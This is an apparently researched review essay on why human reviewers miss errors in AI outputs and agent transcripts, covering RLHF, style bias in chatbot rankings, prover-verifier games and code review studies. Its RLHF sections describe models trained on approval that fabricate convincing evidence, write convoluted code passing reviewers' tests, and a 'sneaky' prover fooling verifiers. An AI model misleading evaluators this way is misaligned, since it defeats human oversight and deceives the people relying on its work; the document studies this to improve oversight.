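Of the features tested so far, accurate sources have the best support, because Kim and colleagues added and removed them experimentally. The links were real and relevant to the question, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they opened a source, and 24% of the time when they had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be because more careful people opened sources. Some participants also took the presence of links as a sign of credibility, which would be a problem if the links were broken or irrelevant.

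Sources may also help less when people read them alongside a convincing explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read only Wikipedia passages were correct on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. People who read the passages together with ChatGPT's explanation were correct on 43%, but with 16 people in each group this difference wasn't statistically significant. The equivalent for an agent would be a final report that links each claim to the tool result behind it. In the aquarium run, there would be no tool result to link to the child price.

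The evidence on visible contradictions is weaker. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. When Si and colleagues asked people how they had reached their decisions, contradictions were the most common reason for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation, at 41%.

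Many readers miss contradictions between an analysis and its conclusion. All seven wrong outputs in Friedman and colleagues' study ended with a conclusion that didn't fit the analysis, and people caught only a quarter to a half of them. Such contradictions are useful clues, but a wrong explanation can be consistent throughout.

Stated uncertainty helps only if it matches how likely the answer is to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalyzing only the ratings from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, people's discrimination and calibration were better than with the default explanations. This was a simulation using existing data, and nobody used a model that expressed its doubts reliably. People's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful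 doesn't tell you the correct one. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an answer might benefit more.

But a model's confidence isn't always informative. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw those probabilities were no more accurate overall than students who saw only the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used uncertainty marks on individual words as an "attention guide" to what needed checking. Others noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, and relied on it less.

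Two research groups also tried giving readers arguments both for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues found that this lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%, a difference that could be chance in a study of that size. Si and colleagues found a larger effect. When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read both sides were correct 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who read only that explanation. But when the one-sided explanation was right, reading both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. The d' calculated from these averages is about 0.75 whether people read one side or both, so the second argument seems to have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right from wrong.

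## How training on human approval can make errors harder to see

Language models write confident, complete-sounding answers partly because people prefer such answers. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model can get higher ratings either by answering correctly more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

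### From people's choices to a reward

RLHF has three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Second, developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training on human approval never requires anyone to know the correct answer. A reward model stands in for human raters because having people rate every answer would cost too much, and it reproduces their mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers when they can't check the answer, the reward model will score confident answers highly.

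Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Raters approve 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 66. If training corrected ten of the wrong answers, and raters approved right and wrong answers each at the same rate as before, approvals would rise to 72. If training instead made the wrong answers more convincing without changing which answers were right, and raters approved 24 of the wrong ones, approvals would rise to 78. The reward would increase twice as much even though the model was no more accurate. Raters would catch 40% of the wrong answers instead of 70%, with no change in false alarms, which is the same kind of loss as between reviewers A and C in the earlier example.

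Which of these happens depends on what is easier for the model to learn. The danger is greatest when the model can't do the task well and the raters can't check it well.

People's preferences can also be less firm than the first step assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted choices. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the choices was enough to halve the reward signal, but it hardly changed the models' accuracy at predicting choices, so a developer relying on that standard check could miss the damage.

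### The Wen experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval misleads real people. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run their own tests.

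The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

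| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper reports that false acceptance rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and both are relative increases of about 60%. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed.

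The last column suggests that evaluators got worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept outputs. If they had only become more willing to accept, they would also have rejected fewer right outputs, which would have offset some of the extra mistakes. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

Less effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the questions, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, but this is weak evidence about effort because they couldn't have taken longer.

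### How the trained models misled people

In the question-answering task, the untrained model's errors were often easy to spot because it invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Training had removed the kind of contradiction that readers in Si and colleagues' experiment most often mentioned when they correctly rejected a wrong explanation.

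The programs also misled people by becoming harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

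So approval-based training can make errors harder to see without making the text more fluent. In both tasks, the outputs passed the checks people actually made.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, using the answer key or the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", because the reward didn't encourage good explanations.

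### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what was left. The reward models never received the passage at all. Because the question-answering model usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't recognise a correct answer, training could reward only persuasive arguments.

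They then repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result to the missing text. However, when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must have mattered too.

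Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest AI companies, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The original paper mentioned neither choice and described its training as standard, so the critics are more convincing about how typical the setup was. Even so, a reviewer who reads an agent's final report without opening the tool results is in much the same position as that reward model.

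Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these particular models still stands, but the size of the effect under ordinary training is uncertain. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

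A newer paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) also became more common. The paper did not measure whether people missed more errors.

### Why long and heavily formatted answers win

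The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned from Chatbot Arena votes, so any taste for style in those votes could affect training. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site estimated how much style mattered. Its rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in strength. To separate style from content, LMSYS added terms for style:

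P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a number into a probability. Each z measures how much more of one style feature (length, lists, headers or bold text) A's answer has than B's. For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for far more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates every β and γ together, and the new ranking uses only the β values.

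The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, a chatbot whose answer is one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong chatbot would win about 56% of the time. That advantage is modest in a single vote, but it can change the rankings considerably because the scores of leading chatbots are close. When LMSYS omitted length from the equation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

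| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These figures are from August 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five, but ranking sites still make such adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which gives rankings for September 2025, describes controls for length, formatting and loading time.

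The adjustment is limited because LMSYS used existing votes and didn't vary style experimentally. An answer that works through a maths problem step by step is longer and more likely to be correct, so removing the effect of length may also remove some real quality. The votes also measure preference, and people may reasonably prefer a well-organised answer. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that length misleads people, because it compared trust with correctness.

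Elaborate writing can also mislead the language models that AI developers use as judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict without written reasoning. JEV was 1.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 across the main public benchmarks, but 13.5 points less accurate on pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written. JEV's confidence was also a poorer guide to its mistakes on those pairs. It was lower for a wrong verdict than for a correct one 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the answers matched in style. The accuracy gaps compare two judges, so they don't show how often GPT-6 chose the elaborate wrong answer.

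### Rewarding work that a weaker checker can verify

Adjusting for style corrects a ranking but doesn't make errors easier to find. Training for checkability instead rewards a model when a weaker checker can verify its work.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to judge. A model trained this way on grade-school maths problems became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

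The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier. The prover used about a thousand times as much computation in its initial training. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.

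After each round, the verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled it, so it gradually became harder to fool and the sneaky prover had to keep finding new tricks. The helpful prover had to write solutions that this verifier could recognise as correct.

People who took no part in the training also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those from the model before training, and more of them were right. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed.

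Training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness did, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the original figures as 60% correct with checkability training and 80% with correctness training.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to find right answers, and a translator rewrites each solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover, trained much like Kirchner and colleagues', was right 22.3% of the time. This gap may overstate the advantage of using two models, because the single prover had to write its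 proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could have been a main cause of its low score.

The translator therefore preserved accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether it helped people find errors. They report only that its solutions generally became shorter and more structured. For agents, a translated account could also make an answer easier to verify without showing how the agent had reached it, which evaluators often want to learn from a transcript.

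Without special training, more accurate models tend to produce reasoning that is less useful to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the beginnings of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. A model's accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with the usefulness of its traces. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so accuracy and usefulness can go together. The study tested weak models rather than people, and continuing a correct solution is a different task from recognizing that a solution is wrong.

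Checkability training also needs correct answers to learn from, and Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of fairly easy maths problems. Their training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, while a verifier of equal size led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which models question each other without further training, describes a similar problem: a verifier working near the limit of its ability may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones.

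With agents, it also matters what the verifier has access to. A verifier given only the aquarium agent's final report could confirm the arithmetic, but it would also need the ticket page to learn to reject the answer for the right reason.

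## What code review shows about clean code and large changes

Code review is the best-studied activity that resembles checking an agent's work. Reviewers read long, technical material, and their tools record who commented on what and whether the change was accepted. Errors are easier to count than in most transcripts, because researchers can plant a bug and count how many reviewers report it, or look up which approved changes developers later had to fix.

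In a pull request, a developer or an agent proposes changes to a project's code. A reviewer reads the old and new lines side by side, comments on any problems, and approves the changes or asks for more work.

A code reviewer sees the finished change, usually with a short description, but not the steps that led to it, so research on code review applies better to judging an agent's output than to following its reasoning. Fluent code has a tidy structure, familiar names and helpful comments, which make it easy for programmers to read. They call code "idiomatic" when it follows the usual conventions of its language.

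### Assertions that look right

An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false when the line runs. Some researchers have suggested that language models could write assertions about what a program should do, so that developers could review a few short statements instead of the whole program. This would work only if developers could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

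In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judge assertions written by an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period. Each item showed a short function, a description of what it should do, and an assertion about its result. The programmers assumed that the function worked and decided whether the assertion described it correctly. Each person judged ten items, drawn from 26 functions that each had one correct and one incorrect assertion.

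The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Those averages give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3, so the programmers leaned towards acceptance, but their larger problem was difficulty telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. With a stricter criterion of c = 0, they would have rejected about 62% of the incorrect assertions and about 38% of the correct ones.

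Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong, so a team couldn't have used it to decide which judgments to check again. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy either.

The hardest error to catch was in an assertion about a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With clearer variable names, the wrong assertion is:

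`assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])`

It goes through the first list and keeps every element that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then sorts what it kept and checks that this equals the result. Each part seems to match one of the description's requirements for shared elements, sorted order and no duplicates.

Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion checks for duplicates in the result, which has none, instead of in the first list. Because 1 is also in the second list, the assertion keeps both 1s, compares "1" with "1, 1", and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

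Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five of the functions. The developers often compared the assertion with the description one clause at a time. That works well when the assertion lacks a condition, but here every condition seems to be present, so a reviewer has to try a list with a duplicate in it to find the error. The developers used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a problem they already suspected. Reviewers may therefore never try a counterexample on an assertion that looks right. In the main experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it.

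Results varied widely between functions. For one about matching parentheses, people rejected the wrong assertion 82% of the time but accepted the right one only 18% of the time. The overall gap between 74% and 49% therefore depends partly on which 26 functions the researchers used.

### What comments added

The experiment shows that people often accept plausible code. It doesn't show that polish is the reason, because it didn't compare tidy assertions with clumsy ones. The researchers instead varied the comment explaining each assertion. Some assertions had no comment, and others had one that described the assertion exactly, added a condition, left one out, or did both.

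Comments didn't help overall, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Even exact comments made no significant difference to accuracy, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on those items than on items without a comment.

Comments that left out a condition harmed judgments the most. For the list function, one such comment states that the result is sorted and contains elements from both lists, but omits that it has no duplicates. The odds of a correct judgment were 42% lower with these comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58). Accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without a comment, though the researchers call that comparison anecdotal. Confidence was higher than without a comment, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

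The evidence for the rise in confidence (p = .005) is stronger than the evidence for the loss of accuracy (p = .037). The experiment tested three kinds of flawed comment, and roughly one in ten experiments like it would produce a result as strong as the accuracy result by chance alone. Still, an incomplete comment is a realistic danger, because everything in it can be true. The final report in the aquarium run is also incomplete.

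### Code labelled as machine-written

Reviewers who know that a model wrote the code might compensate by reading it more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. Each of the 32 software practitioners in the study reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. In two of the files, one or two passages were labelled as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. People had actually written all the code before October 2021. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the code couldn't explain a difference in attention.

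The tracker recorded how long the eye rested on each passage and how far it jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex, but the length of their jumps hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as participants spending more time on the passages without reading them more thoroughly.

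The label's design may explain some of the extra time. It highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. In their reviews, 14 participants used that prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many people found them, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped. They cite earlier work in which developers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers rested their eyes for less time on code with less nesting, which is easier to read. That study comes closer to testing fluency, but readers may need less time to check clear code just as thoroughly.

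### Practitioners' accounts of polished code

Many developers are convinced that polish misleads reviewers. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. They used a language model to label the claims, then worked out by hand which causes and effects the writers had in mind.

"Surface plausibility" is a term for code that looks clean and idiomatic whether or not it is correct. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another said that senior developers were approving idiomatic code with subtle bugs, and a third said that reviewers approve polished code faster because it looks professional.

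The writers also blamed other things, which the researchers treat separately from polish. Agents produce so much code that reviewers start to skim, and hours of reviewing tire them out. Reviewers may also not know why the code does what it does, because no human author decided it. These problems could make people miss errors in ugly code too. Some developers, however, said they had become more sceptical. One reads agents' code as if it came from a very confident junior developer of moderate ability.

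These are opinions rather than measurements, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as claims for others to test. Developers who discover a bug in code they approved may blame the code's polish in hindsight, and they can't report bugs they never discovered. Some of the writers were also selling review tools, and the researchers say language models may have written some of the posts.

Some evidence points the other way. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs that misled more students after training had become harder to read. Perhaps reviewers miss bugs in tidy code because they see no reason to look for them, and in tangled code because the bugs are hard to find.

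### The Cisco study

Agents can also make reviewing harder by proposing larger changes. SmartBear, a company that sold code review software, tried to measure the effect of size in a well-known study that ended in 2006. It followed 50 Cisco developers for ten months as they used its product to review every change to a conferencing system. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code.

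SmartBear wrote in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* that reviewers reported far fewer defects per line when a change was longer than 200 lines. The company concluded that they were doing a worse job on large changes, and recommended a limit of 200 lines, with 400 as the absolute maximum.

The trouble with this conclusion is that defects found per line, or defect density, depends on two things:

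defects found per line = defects present per line × share of defects found

SmartBear measured only defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Suppose a 100-line change contains five defects and the reviewer finds four. A second change has 1,000 lines, most of which only rename a variable. It contains ten defects, and the reviewer finds eight. Defect density falls from 40 to 8 per thousand lines, although the reviewer found 80% of the defects both times.

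Something like this may well have happened at Cisco. The average review covered 1,280 lines, so some changes must have been very large, and such changes often include moved, renamed or automatically generated code. To tell the two explanations apart, SmartBear would have needed to know how many defects the reviewers missed.

Another of SmartBear's findings also depends heavily on interpretation. In about 15% of the reviews, the code's developer had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects. The reasoning that SmartBear applied to large changes would imply that the notes made reviewers less effective. The company considered this possibility, in which reviewers just check that the code matches the notes, but also considered that developers might find their own mistakes while writing them. It read 300 of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and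 thinking about other parts of the code, and decided that the notes were a good thing.

SmartBear took a low defect density as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large, and as a sign of good code when the change had notes. Both interpretations could be right, but the measure can't confirm either. The company also had a commercial interest in the results, and its article leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to a book for them.

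### Experiments on size

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small change and two larger ones. The developers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. This is better evidence than Cisco's that size matters, because the researchers planted the defects and knew how many there were to find. But the study used only one small change, and the defects in it may have been easier to spot.

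Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Developers with more working memory were better at finding defects that require combining information from several parts of the code, but hardly any better at finding other kinds. Catching the error in the aquarium run also requires combining information this way.

If large changes are a problem, splitting them might help. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) planted three defects in a change to a small Java game and asked 28 developers and students to review it. Half received the change as a single pull request, and the other half received it as two, one adding a new feature and the other reorganising existing code.

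Dividing the change didn't help people find more defects. The 14 people with one pull request found 20 of a possible 42, and the 14 people with two found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. But the group with two pull requests raised only one false alarm, compared with six in the other group (p = .03). Both groups took about 14 minutes. The change had about 100 lines, well below SmartBear's limit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a change of 1,000 lines. It does suggest that presenting a change more neatly can reduce false alarms without helping reviewers find more defects.

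### First and last files

Size also matters because reviewers of a large change reach some files only after reading many others. Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects the chance that a reviewer finds a bug in it. The change was the same length for every reviewer, so the experiment separates the effect of position from the effect of size.

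Their 106 participants reviewed five files of about 50 lines each. The first and last files each contained one bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One bug was an unchecked corner case. Customers at membership level 2 should have received a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other was a missing "break", the command that ends a case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then doubled it.

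| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the corner-case bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Odds exaggerate the difference somewhat, and in terms of probability, reviewers were about 40% less likely to find it. The difference for the missing break was in the same direction but not statistically significant, possibly because a missing break looks wrong by itself, while reviewers can spot the corner case only by comparing the code with its documentation.

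Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so less time on the later file is a likely cause. About three quarters of participants said the position of the bugs had not influenced their results.

Developers worry about file order. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best choice. Nearly two thirds were either concerned that alphabetical order made them miss bugs or unsure whether it did.

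*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects to see whether file order matters in real projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file included a fix for a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position.

That effect is much smaller than in the experiment (Cohen's d = 0.044), and it may not be due to order. A file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, so a file's position is correlated with the size of the pull request. Files late in the alphabet may also contain different kinds of code.

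The measure of missed bugs is also crude. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' messages, and a fix may address a bug that predates the earlier review or was introduced after it. Errors of this kind tend to make real differences look smaller, so the true effect of position could be larger than 0.044.

In the same data, each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds at every size, the odds for a file in a 20-file pull request are about a quarter of those for a file in a 5-file one. Some files without comments may have needed none, for instance because only a name had changed.

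However, smaller pull requests didn't always have a lower rate of missed bugs. The rate was above 60% for those with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers also use small changes to fix bugs, and a file that has just needed one fix may soon need another. These results are therefore weak evidence for recommending ten files per pull request.

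### Is scrutiny of agents' code fading?

Agents now write entire pull requests, and studies disagree about whether people are checking them more or less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues analysed public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that these projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people.

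In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying trend among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that ended in a request for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the others were only comments. The average number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

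The team attributes this to habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences. They can rule out growing leniency toward all code, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The changes hadn't become smaller either.

But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents were updated during 2025. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues consider this less likely because reviewers who became more approving also wrote fewer comments, and they argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. The number of comments doesn't show how closely a reviewer inspected the code, though, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully and finds nothing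 wrong will approve it without comment.

A better argument is that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, whereas improvements to an agent should affect all reviewers at about the same time. But each reviewer's experience also grew over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. Agarwal and colleagues report that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had given the agent its task.

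That figure also affects the more hopeful result. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code received either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether they counted that developer as an independent reviewer. Language models now review many patches too, and researchers who don't filter out their comments can mistake them for human review.

Both trends could be real. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what happened during reviews, mostly in an earlier period. If people review half of all faulty changes and catch 60% of the faults in them, they catch 30% overall. If they later review 86% of faulty changes but catch only 35% of the faults in them, they still catch about 30% overall. Neither team counted the errors that got through, so it is unclear whether more reviews have improved oversight.

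## How length hides the steps that matter

Code reviewers may miss more bugs in files they reach late, and an agent's transcript can be much longer than a code change. In a transcript with hundreds of steps, a reviewer may never read the one that contains the error. Length can therefore make even an alert, sceptical reviewer miss errors when the writing is plain.

### The odds of reading the right step

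To catch an error, a reviewer has to read the step where it shows and then recognise it as an error:

chance of a catch = chance of reading the faulty step × chance of recognising the fault

Suppose one step in a 200-step run is faulty. A reviewer has time to read 60 steps, chosen at random, and recognises the fault 70% of the time when they read the faulty step. They have a 60/200, or 30%, chance of reading that step, so their chance of catching the fault is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Even a reviewer who recognised the fault whenever they read it would catch it only 30% of the time.

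The table shows how the odds change in other situations. Recognition stays at 70% throughout, and the reviewer always reads 60 steps.

| Situation | Chance of reading what is needed | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, one faulty | 30% | 21% |
| 400 steps, one faulty | 15% | 10.5% |
| 200 steps, with a signpost that usually leads to the fault | 90% | 63% |
| 200 steps, with the fault visible in any of three | 66% | 46–51% |
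| 200 steps, with the fault visible only by comparing two | 9% | 6% |

A signpost, such as a warning or a link from a claim in the final report to the step behind it, helps only if it points to the right place. If it led the reviewer to the faulty step 10% of the time, the catch rate would fall to 7%, which is worse than reading at random.

An error that leaves several traces gives the reviewer several chances to catch it. The probability of catching it is 51% if the reviewer has a fresh chance to recognise each trace, and 46% if a reviewer who fails to recognise one trace would fail to recognise them all. An error that shows only in a comparison, like the one in the aquarium run, is much harder to catch.

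Skimming covers more steps in the same time, but less carefully. A reviewer who skims all 200 steps does better than one who reads 60 carefully only if skimming reveals the fault more than 21% of the time. Skimming seems likely to reveal an error message that often, but not the word "estimate" in the middle of a paragraph.

Reading more steps also creates more chances for a false alarm. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and rejects any run with a flagged step, would reject 45% of correct 60-step runs and 87% of correct 200-step runs. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to ignore weaker signs of trouble, and so would miss more real faults.

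In this model, length makes a reviewer less likely to read the faulty step. Fluency could make the reviewer less likely to recognise the fault, or make them stop reading sooner. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tested AI judges on long computer-use runs, found that choosing the relevant evidence and working out what it implied both contributed to judging a run.

### A quarter of the steps

Zhang and colleagues labelled 96 web runs to identify evidence steps, the ones a reviewer needs to verify the answer. An evidence step might contain a fact used in the answer, or a search term, filter or sorting order that determined what the agent found. Loading a home page, scrolling, hitting a login wall and repeating a failed search didn't count.

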